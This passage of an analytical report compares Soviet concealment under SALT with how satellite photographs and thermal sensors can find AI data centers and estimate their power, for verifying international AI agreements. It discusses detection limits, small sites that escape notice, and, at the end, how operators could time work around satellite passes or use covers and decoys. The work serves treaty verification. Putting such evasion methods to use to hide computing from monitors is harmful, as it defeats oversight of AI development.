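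The formula assumes that exposure wipes out the gain. But as Perry warned, a country that has already deployed part of a weapon may get to keep it. If it keeps the whole gain, the threshold in this example rises to 40 percent, which is still far below the chance of detecting a new group of silos over two years of construction.

Secret silos would also have added little compared with what the 1972 agreement allowed. The Soviets could legally add 500 warheads by replacing 100 single-warhead SS-11s with six-warhead SS-19s. A hundred hidden SS-11 silos would have added only 100. The Heritage Foundation's complaint that SALT I legitimized the Soviet buildup supports Graybeal on this point, because if the agreement already permitted most of what the Soviets wanted, they had little reason to violate it.

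The same reasoning predicts cheating where detection is unlikely and the gain is large. The Soviet biological weapons program fits that prediction, since the 1972 convention had no inspectors and satellites could not photograph the inside of laboratories. Graybeal's argument is therefore good evidence about silos but weak evidence about Soviet honesty in general. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called the radar near Krasnoyarsk an apparently isolated case that negotiators could resolve, but the Soviets later admitted it was a violation.

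### What the dates support

If the Soviets concealed things in order to cheat on SALT, they should have started or increased the concealment once there were limits to evade, and focused it on the weapons the agreements limited. If they concealed things out of habit, they should have done so before the talks and continued much the same.

Concealment from satellites was older than SALT. General Sozinov urged it in a secret 1966 article, three years before the talks opened, as a way to protect air defense sites in a war. But according to Military Space's *ACDA* (1984), an industry newsletter article, the advisory committee's study described a major program to deceive American surveillance that the Soviets had started during the SALT I talks.

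A new, centrally run program could have started then even though the idea was older. But the United States also launched its first Hexagon satellite during the talks. Soviet officers who knew or guessed that American cameras were improving would have had a reason to hide more at about the same time, even without a treaty. The committee's evidence was secret, so outsiders could not check which explanation fitted it better.

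Habit explains 1974 less well. Analysts saw a substantial increase in concealment that year, which led to the American complaint, and a constant habit does not explain a sudden change. Some of the apparent increase may have come from closer American attention, since a working group on compliance had started looking for concealment in early 1973, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

New missiles explain the timing better. The Soviets began deploying the first of four new ICBMs in 1974, as the Heritage Foundation itself noted, and three of the four carried multiple warheads. They were also testing the mobile SS-16 at Plesetsk. Most armies hide a new weapon more carefully than an old one, because the enemy has more to learn from it. The locations also fit this explanation, since two of the three examples the Americans took to Geneva in 1975 came from test ranges.

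Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980) reports congressional accusations that the Soviets were encrypting test data from a new version of the SS-18, a sea-launched cruise missile and the missile for the Typhoon submarine. They were also camouflaging new missile submarines. Yet they made little effort to hide an exercise in reloading 25 to 40 SS-18 silos, although critics considered the exercise a breach of the intent of SALT II. Some congressional experts thought the Soviets were deliberately showing it off.

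New weapons explain when and where concealment grew, but a government that meant to cheat would hide its new weapons too. The explanation also fits 1975 less well, because concealment stopped expanding soon after the American complaint even though the missile programs continued. Soviet officials may have decided that more nets were not worth the argument, or crews may have already covered everything they wanted to cover.

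An old habit of secrecy and a group of new missiles fit the dates of Soviet concealment better than a plan to evade SALT does. Such a plan would not explain why Soviet officers were already urging concealment in 1966, or why so much of the later concealment involved a mobile missile that the 1972 agreement did not limit.

### How much concealment should change an estimate

Concealment is evidence of cheating only if cheaters conceal more often than honest states do. Let p now be the probability that a state is cheating, as judged before anyone sees concealment. Let c be the chance that a cheater conceals, and h the chance that an honest state does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of cheating after someone sees concealment is:

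P = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × h)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent estimate that the Soviets are cheating, and thinks a cheater would conceal 95 percent of the time. If an honest but secretive state would conceal 80 percent of the time, then:

P = 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.72) ≈ 0.12

The estimate rises only from 10 percent to about 12 percent. If an honest state would conceal only 10 percent of the time, the same observation raises the estimate to about 51 percent. The table also includes a more suspicious analyst, who starts at 60 percent.

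| Estimate before seeing concealment | Honest state conceals 80% of the time | Honest state conceals 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 51% |
| 60% | 64% | 93% |

When a state is secretive, both analysts end up believing roughly what they did before, which may be why the nets changed so few minds. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* observed that the treaty's supporters and opponents both relied on prior assumptions about Soviet behavior.

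The 80 percent figure is an assumption, but it is probably closer to the truth for the Soviet Union than 10 percent. Soviet officers had trained in maskirovka for decades, and the country concealed weapons that no agreement limited. Americans who found the nets alarming may have been judging them by how often their own government would put one up. The United States did sometimes cover its own sites, including Minuteman silos, which it put shelters over.

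A long list of concealments is much stronger evidence of cheating than a single case only if the concealments are independent of each other. If ten nets were independent, each would multiply the odds of cheating by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and together they would raise a 10 percent estimate to about 38 percent. But if one standing order required every test range to cover its equipment, the ten nets would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

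The Soviet response to a complaint could be more informative. Suppose an honest state removes a cover half the time when someone objects, and a cheater does so one time in five. Removing the cover would then lower the estimated chance of cheating from 12 percent to about 5 percent. The Soviets removed the net over the test silo in 1977. This would be weaker evidence of honesty if they had already finished the work underneath, because a cheater would then have had no reason to keep the net.

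### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Comparing how often Soviet crews covered weapons inside and outside the treaty would have helped distinguish habitual secrecy from an intent to cheat. If they covered tanks, air defense radars and short-range missiles as often as ICBMs, habit would be the more likely explanation. Intent would be more likely if they mainly covered features that SALT limited, such as the width of a silo or the number of launch tubes on a submarine. To make this comparison, analysts would have had to record uncovered equipment as well as covered equipment.

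They could also have compared when the concealment of each weapon began. If it began with the first test of each new missile, whether or not a treaty covered the missile, that would point to ordinary military secrecy. It would be more suspicious for concealment to begin when a particular limit took effect, especially if the weapon was old and familiar to the Americans.

Records from inside the Soviet government would be better evidence of intent than either comparison. They could show whether officials ordered concealment to keep American analysts from learning a missile's accuracy, which would support the case for secrecy, or to keep them from counting extra launchers, which would support the case for cheating. The Kataev papers come closest to such records for ICBMs, and they show no sign of hidden silos. Defectors' accounts of the biological weapons program show that its secrecy did hide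 a violation.

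## What satellite photographs show of an AI data center

A large AI data center, like an SS-20 base with its sliding-roof garages, has parts that few other buildings have, and most of them are outdoors. Anyone can now buy satellite pictures with a ground resolution of 30 centimeters, about twice as fine as Gambit's in the 1960s, so researchers outside government do much of the analysis in public.

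### Electricity in, heat out

A company trains a large AI model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks inside large, flat-roofed buildings called data halls. The biggest sites draw a gigawatt or more. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of these sites, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates one gigawatt with the electricity use of about a million American homes.

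Almost all of that electricity turns into heat inside the halls. The chips are small and can be anywhere indoors, but the data center has to release their heat outside.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, which usually looks like rectangular boxes with fans on top and sits on the roof or around the building. The second is a row of backup generators, usually diesel, along the side of the building. The third is a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States, it is typically a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

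The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, describes these features in more detail. Most are recognizable at 50-centimeter resolution. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones that may be distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters. Generators have no visible fans. A building as large as a data hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

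Some sites don't fit these guidelines. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, as are many water-cooled chillers. A substation next to a data hall may also serve a different customer.

### From fans to megawatts

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI starts with its cooling. The group compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

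IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. The group assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information.

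One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies:

144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

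The two figures differ by less than 1 percent, but the permit confirms only the capacity of the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power for each building, less than 40 percent of the cooling capacity. Lighting and power supplies could not account for a gap that large, but Google may have installed spare towers or left room for growth. A count of cooling towers may therefore be closer to an upper limit on the computing inside than to a measurement of it.

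The specifications suggest that the real capacity of a cooling unit could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. When it could compare the model's result with a figure from another source, such as the number of chips, the result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But the group had adjusted the model using some of the same data, which partly explains the agreement. A separate analysis found that an IT power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is below 71 or above 140.

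Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the group mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an error of 50 percent might have looked plausible.

The model doesn't work on the standard data centers built by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. These buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. The group expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack.

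Even when a building is hard to measure, researchers may recognize it because it looks like others built by the same company. In one case, researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, searched pictures of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site in Indiana. CIA analysts had used the standard layouts of Soviet missile sites to recognize them in much the same way.

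### From megawatts to chips

A second formula converts IT power into a number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the other parts of a server, such as memory, and the other computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for many types of server. With that factor, a building with 79 megawatts of IT power could run about 45,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each, or 65,000 rated at 700 watts.

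The photograph helps only with the IT power. To choose a chip type, the group usually looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. The opening date therefore strongly affects the estimate, as the figures for Omaha show. The last column shows how much each building adds to the site's estimated total.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
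|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The third building has the same power as the first but almost three times the estimated computing capacity, because the researchers assume it has newer chips. If Google replaced the chips in the first building, photographs might show no change except some delivery trucks.

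### Checking what companies announce

Photographs are more reliable for checking construction. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman and said that work had begun. A free picture taken the day before by the European satellite Sentinel-2, with a resolution of only 10 meters, shows the outline of the site and the start of a road, so work had begun as Khazna said.

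On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. A sharper picture from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations, and in late August the steel frame still looked incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the company might have meant something else by "steel structures". But Khazna had also originally promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

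The same study looks at Colossus, the data center that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had labeled two substations on a satellite picture with their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third substation, which appeared later, was about the size of the larger one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply 150 megawatts. The utility's plans for the site confirmed this. The estimate based on the cooling equipment was much wider, about 200 to 500 megawatts, a range that includes a published figure of 300.

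Photographs also revealed a permit violation at Colossus. Officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but pictures taken from an aircraft showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. Comparing the turbine count with the permits is close to what a treaty inspector would do with a declared site, where the location is known and the inspector checks whether the equipment matches the declaration.

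### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, was harder to assess because outsiders had fewer official documents to compare with the pictures. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings there. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment to work out which groups were for AI.

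The roofs examined in the south and west zones held many cooling towers and chillers. In the north zone, one roof had three towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers need more cooling because they tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so the northern buildings probably contain ordinary servers. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that Huawei was late in installing the rest.

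Cottier and Bye estimated that the four finished buildings in the other two zones had cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, and judged that three of them were running. One picture shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also counts parked cars as a sign that a building is in use.

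The site entry lists 170 megawatts for the three running buildings and forecasts 216 once the fourth opens, well below 286, because Epoch AI scaled down its estimates to account for empty racks. It relied on a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent for the whole Horinger development area, which could not have been determined from photographs of the roofs.

The researchers inferred the types and numbers of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that it installed them about four months after selling them. This gave roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent confidence interval for that total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s.

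The estimate is precise enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and the top of the interval would be only about 12 percent. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same evidence could not show whether Huawei was complying.

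Satellites had many chances to photograph the construction at Horinger. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. That is five months less than the quickest group of silos at Yoshkar-Ola took, but satellites now pass over far more often.

### How much of the world's AI computing Epoch AI has found

When the database opened in November 2025, its 13 American sites held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of that capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

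Epoch AI calculates this share by dividing the capacity at the sites it has found by a total estimated from chip sales. The interval is wide because both numbers are uncertain. American analysts in the Cold War had no comparable total for Soviet missiles.

The 46 percent also doesn't measure how well satellites detect data centers, because researchers learned of many sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases, and then used satellite pictures to locate and measure them. A *New York Times* report led them to the Amazon sites in Mississippi. A government hiding a data center would try to avoid such publicity.

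The other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden, because the group looks mainly for the largest sites, has searched the United States most thoroughly, and leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024. It also thinks that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide a significant amount of computing.

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. High-resolution pictures are also expensive for private researchers, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, pictures of all 9.6 million square kilometers of China would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, but it could also use free Sentinel-2 images to find newly cleared land and buy detailed pictures only of those places, much as the United States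 used Corona to find targets for Gambit.

### Why small sites are harder to recognize

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested whether a computer program could recognize data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program identified every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

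Cooling explains much of the difference in how easily large and small data centers can be identified in satellite photographs. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, so a tower beside a building this small stands out. At 1 megawatt, operators can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At about 0.1 megawatts, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

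In Clymer's analysis, the largest site the program missed had 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between that and 10 megawatts. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, since a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also describes facilities above about 10 megawatts as readily detectable by satellite.

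A high detection rate is useful in a search only if there are few false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If a program checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, possibly more than the number of real data centers. Analysts would have to examine each flagged building.

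A site just below 10 megawatts can still hold thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The paper on dark compute gives 32 megawatts for roughly 20,000 H100 chips, which implies about 6,000 at 10 megawatts. These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the building.

### What the roof hides

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that photographs of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install. But the layout doesn't show which chips will go into the racks.

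The user is often unknown too, because AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. The Omaha entry lists Google as the owner of the chips but marks Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not even distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, although cooling could help. The work at Horinger suggests this is a little too pessimistic, because the cooling equipment there did distinguish the buildings that probably held AI chips from those that probably didn't. Thermal images might also help by showing whether a site is giving off heat.

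An analyst who had found the right building and estimated its power well still could not tell from a photograph whether its chips were training a model. A company can use the same chips to train a model one month and answer users' questions the next, and the fans on the roof run in both cases. A treaty that limited training but allowed other uses would raise the problem American officials had with the IIIX silos, which they could count from above but not see inside.

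## What thermal sensors show of an AI data center

A photograph can show that a data center has cooling equipment, but often not whether the equipment is running. Heat is better evidence of that, because servers release nearly all the energy they use as heat. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the data center of that name had about 946 megawatts of IT power in August 2026. At full load it would release that much heat, plus the heat from its fans, pumps and power supplies.

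An operator can't keep a data center's heat indoors, but a satellite measures only the infrared radiation from outside surfaces, and most of the heat leaves in other ways. This weakens the argument in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) that infrared imaging is "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers because the heat from computing hardware is "difficult to mask".

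### How the heat leaves

In an air-cooled system, fans blow outdoor air across warm coils. Removing 10 megawatts of heat takes about 550 cubic meters of air a second if the air warms by 15°C. A cooling tower removes most of its heat by evaporating water, about 4 liters a second for 10 megawatts.

Thermal satellites can't easily detect the warm air, because they use wavelengths that pass through air so that they can observe the ground. They record the temperature of the roof, the coils and the metal casings.

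The radiation from each square meter of a surface is:

M = ε σ T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature. Suppose a cooling array covers 1,000 square meters and is at 42°C, while its surroundings are at 27°C. If both have an emissivity of 0.95, the array radiates about 530 watts per square meter and the surroundings about 436. The array therefore radiates 94 kilowatts more than the same area of its surroundings. If it is getting rid of 10 megawatts of heat, this difference is less than 1 percent of the total.

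The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so very hot objects are much easier to find. A surface at 1,800 kelvins radiates almost 1,300 times as much as the same surface at 300 kelvins. Friedland (2025), in a University of Wisconsin–Madison poster on satellite data and energy, describes a system that uses a low-resolution sensor to monitor more than 20,000 gas flares and other hot sites every night. A data center's cooling equipment is only slightly warmer than its surroundings, so an analyst needs a higher-resolution image.

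### One cooling array at two resolutions

Each pixel in a thermal image records the average radiation from everything inside it. At a ground resolution of 100 meters, a pixel covers 10,000 square meters, so the array fills a tenth of it. The array raises the pixel's temperature by about:

0.1 × 15°C = 1.5°C

(Averaging the radiation instead of the temperatures gives 1.6°C.) If the array lies where four pixels meet, each warms by only about 0.4°C.

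At 3.5-meter resolution, a pixel covers about 12 square meters. The array now fills roughly 80 pixels, and those away from its edges show the full 15°C difference. An analyst could see the array's outline and perhaps which units are off.

Whole buildings are large enough for the coarser sensor, but its pixels show mostly roof, and little of a data center's heat leaves through the roof. Epoch AI gives the area of the main buildings as 0.07 square kilometers at Colossus and 0.36 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, or about 7 and 36 of the sensor's 100-meter pixels.

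### Sun, wind and roofing

A dark roof in summer sunshine can be 30°C hotter than the air even if the building is empty. A chiller next to it may not stand out, and a busy cooling tower may look like a cool spot because evaporation keeps it close to the air temperature. Night is better for thermal imaging, although roofs and paving keep releasing the day's heat for hours after sunset. Wind cools surfaces, so the same chiller looks cooler on a windy day, and cloud blocks the view altogether.

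Roofing materials cause a subtler error. Two surfaces at 27°C with emissivities of 0.95 and 0.90 appear almost 4°C apart, ignoring reflected sky radiation. That difference is more than twice the effect of the cooling array on a 100-meter pixel. Bare metal has a much lower emissivity, so a warm metal duct can look cold. Great Data Products' *Fit for Purpose* (2026) describes a global map of extreme surface temperatures whose makers left gaps where they had no emissivity data rather than guess.

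An analyst can avoid some of these errors by comparing similar buildings in the same image. Two identical halls side by side have the same weather and roofing, so a temperature difference between their chillers probably comes from the load.

Comparing surface temperatures before and after a data center opens is less reliable. Futurism's *Hot Commodity* reports on a study that found the ground surface was 2°C (3.6°F) warmer on average after a data center opened, with warming up to 10 kilometers away. If servers were the cause, even a coarse satellite sensor could detect when a data center started up. The writer Andy Masley argues that the study's method does not support its conclusions.

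A simple calculation supports Masley's doubts. If Colossus 2's 946 megawatts spread evenly over a circle 10 kilometers in radius, they would add about 3 watts per square meter, while sunlight averages nearly 200. Most data centers release far less heat than Colossus 2. Warming near the site more likely comes from the roofs and paving that replaced plants, which get hot in the sun whether or not the servers are on.

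### Landsat, HotSat-2 and drones

The table compares three kinds of thermal sensor that people outside government could use in 2026.

| | Landsat 8 and 9 | HotSat-2 | Drone with a thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground resolution | 100 m | 3.5 m | About 10 cm from a height of 100 m |
| Wavelength | 10.6–12.5 µm | 3.7–5 µm | Usually 8–14 µm |
| Revisit time | 8 days with both satellites | About half a day at best | As often as someone can fly |
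| Main limits | Large pixels, cloud | Small scenes, cloud | Permission to fly |

Landsat's images are free and go back decades. The satellites usually pass in mid-morning, when the sun has already begun to warm the roofs.

HotSat-2 belongs to the British company SatVu. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite* gives its launch date as 30 March 2026 and its equator crossing time as noon local time, so it passes over most places around noon and midnight. SatNews (2026) reports that SatVu began selling its images on 29 June and hopes to offer up to 20 observations a day with a fleet of ten or more satellites, or about two a day for each satellite. SatVu released the first images from its next satellite in December, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026).

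HotSat-2 benefits from using shorter wavelengths because they give a sharper picture with a mirror of the same size, and because radiation at these wavelengths changes more with temperature. Near 27°C, each extra degree adds about 3.7 percent to the radiation at 4.3 micrometers but only 1.5 percent at 11. But surfaces also reflect some sunlight at the shorter wavelengths, which makes noon images harder to read.

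Exact temperatures are also hard to measure. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) explains that satellites measuring sea temperature compare two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to correct for water vapor in the air. HotSat-2 doesn't have these channels, so its images are probably better for comparing two chillers' temperatures than for measuring the exact temperature of either.

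One HotSat image covers 16 square kilometers, so photographing all of China once would take 600,000 of them. The satellite is useful for checking sites that analysts have already found. American reconnaissance satellites may have better thermal cameras, but their performance is secret.

Drones give by far the clearest thermal pictures and can photograph a building from the side. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that a government can refuse to let them fly. A treaty could require governments to admit drones, as it could inspectors, but states could not count on them as national technical means.

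### Thermal images of real sites

Little independent evidence shows how well thermal images reveal whether a data center is running. A Landsat 8 image in Friedland's poster, based on data from the first five months of 2022, shows the QTS Atlanta 1 data center visibly warmer than its surroundings. A working data center should look this way, but a large dark roof could too. The poster doesn't compare the building with an idle one or with an image from before it opened, and it lists changes over time as future work.

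The clearest case comes from SynMax, a company that sells such monitoring. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (SynMax, 2026) describes a drone flight on 9 March 2026 over the cloud company Nebius's data center in Vineland, New Jersey. An industry database listed two 50-megawatt buildings there as operational, one since October 2025 and the other since February 2026.

Crews were still putting up steel columns and wall panels at the second building, which an ordinary photograph would have shown. The first building looked finished and had all its cooling units on the roof, but the units were uniformly cold in the thermal images. SynMax already had reasons to doubt that this building was running, because its model of construction times had suggested a delay and its satellite monitoring had not yet classified the building as complete. The thermal images were more direct evidence that it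 was not running.

SynMax was advertising its service and published neither temperatures nor later confirmation from Nebius. Its conclusion is still probably right, because a building running at close to 50 megawatts would have had to release its heat somewhere, although a few racks under test could have gone unnoticed.

Thermal images also helped at Colossus, where ordinary photographs had shown 35 gas turbines but not how many were running. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, released thermal images showing that xAI was running more than 30 of them. This was an easier test than detecting a working chiller, because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter. The images showed that the site was generating electricity, and one could infer that the servers were using it.

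SatVu's best-known example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company said its image made clear "which parts of the facility are active and which remain dormant", according to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Comparing the image with the mine's electricity records would test the claim, but SatVu's announcements don't include such a comparison.

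The company has also exaggerated what it can do. In January 2026, SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promised investors monitoring that "works 24/7, regardless of weather". No thermal satellite can see through thick cloud, and SatVu had no working satellite at the time. ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the company's first satellite operated only from June to December 2023, so any SatVu satellite image of Rockdale from before HotSat-2 must date from those months.

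SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that HotSat-2 recorded activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil. But SatVu didn't publish the image until 7 May, so outsiders can't tell whether its analysts would have interpreted the image the same way without the announcement.

### Looking for a steady temperature

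An AI data center may run at close to full power all day and night, while an office turns down its cooling in the evening. Analysts could therefore look for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range around the clock.

The temperature of the roof is unlikely to show whether a data hall is busy. A well-insulated roof lets through about 0.25 watts per square meter for each degree of difference between inside and outside. If the hall is 20°C warmer than the air, that is 5 watts per square meter, enough to warm the outer surface by about 0.3°C. The midday sun can deliver more than 800 watts per square meter, so the roof of a busy data hall will warm and cool almost as much as the roof of an empty warehouse.

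The cooling equipment is a better place to look, but its temperature isn't steady either, because it follows the outdoor air. For example, a dry cooler that stays 15°C warmer than the air under a constant load will warm from 25°C to 40°C as the air warms from 10°C at midnight to 25°C at noon. An analyst should look for a steady difference from the air temperature, which requires weather data for the time of each image.

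The load may not be constant. People ask AI models more questions at some hours than at others, and training runs stop when equipment fails. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta that had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Most of these stops would probably be too short for a satellite that passes twice a day to detect.

Many other businesses also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing about electricity records, list cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges, aluminum and other smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. Sites that use electricity steadily usually release heat steadily, so these would be false alarms in a thermal search too. An analyst could rule out some of them, such as smelters, which have surfaces much hotter than any chiller.

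Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to rule out because they are also buildings full of chips, fans and transformers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. SatVu itself calls the Rockdale mine a data center. An ordinary photograph may help distinguish them, since many mines lack the rows of backup generators typical of AI sites. Miners need backup less because a power cut costs them some income but doesn't interrupt a service to customers.

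A steady temperature difference is therefore weak evidence that an unknown building is an AI data center, but it is more useful when analysts already suspect the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

### Estimating how hard a site is working

Photographs of cooling equipment show how much heat a site could release, and thermal images can help show how much of that capacity is in use. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha site could handle far more heat than the estimated IT power would produce, so any towers that were cold in several images would probably be spares.

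Warm units are harder to interpret, because operators often run all their fans slowly instead of a few at full speed. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so eight fans at half speed move as much air as four at full speed while using about a quarter of the electricity. All the units could therefore be warm in a building running at half capacity.

The temperature of the units doesn't settle the matter. The heat an air-cooled system removes is:

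Q = ρ c V ΔT

Here ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kg/m³), c is its heat capacity (about 1,005 J/kg per degree), V is the volume of air the fans move each second, and ΔT is how much the air warms. If the fans move 550 cubic meters a second and the air warms by 15°C, Q is about 10 megawatts. If the fans run at half speed and the air warms by the same amount, Q is about 5 megawatts. The two cases could look almost the same in a thermal image, because the image doesn't show how fast the air is moving.

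Repeated images of the same equipment in similar weather are more informative than a single image. *The Urban Observatory* (2019), a study that used an infrared camera to watch a city skyline, shows individual cooling vents on distant buildings switching on and off. HotSat-2 can record at most 60 seconds of video at a time, so it would miss most such changes. But if all of a building's chillers were cold in March and warm in every clear image after April, the building almost certainly started up in between.

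Transformers offer a partly independent check. A transformer that carries 100 megawatts and loses 0.5 percent gives off 500 kilowatts of heat, and most of that loss rises with the square of the current. A large transformer holds tons of oil and takes hours to warm or cool, so its temperature reflects the load over much of the day. An analyst who sees both warm transformers and warm chillers has good reason to think the site is running, although the estimate of its power could still be wrong by a factor of two.

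## Timing, covers and decoys at AI sites

Soviet crews timed their work around satellite passes, covered equipment and built dummies. The operator of an AI data center could try the same methods even after analysts have found the site. No public case shows anyone using them to mislead satellite analysts about an AI site, so the evidence comes mainly from physics, satellite companies' figures and buildings designed for ordinary reasons.

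### Timing

In the 1970s, American satellites might get only one chance in several days to photograph a Soviet site, and the film could then stay in orbit for weeks. Vantor (2026), an American satellite company, says it can photograph the same place up to 15 times a day. It plans to raise that to once every 15 minutes with new satellites, the first of them due in 2027. NASA says that Planet, another American company, photographs the Earth's entire land surface every day with its Dove satellites and can return to one place up to 10 times a day with its sharper SkySats.

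Radar satellites can also image a site at night and through cloud. The Finnish company ICEYE had launched 76 of them by July 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe (2026), though some serve individual governments. How often they can return to one place is less clear. An older ICEYE page gives an average of 20 hours between visits at the equator, while eoPortal's *ICEYE Microsatellites Constellation* projects two visits a day with 48 satellites.

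| Satellites | Finest detail | Chances to see one place |
|---|---|---|
| Corona, 1960s | 1.8 m | About one mission a month, lasting a day to two weeks |
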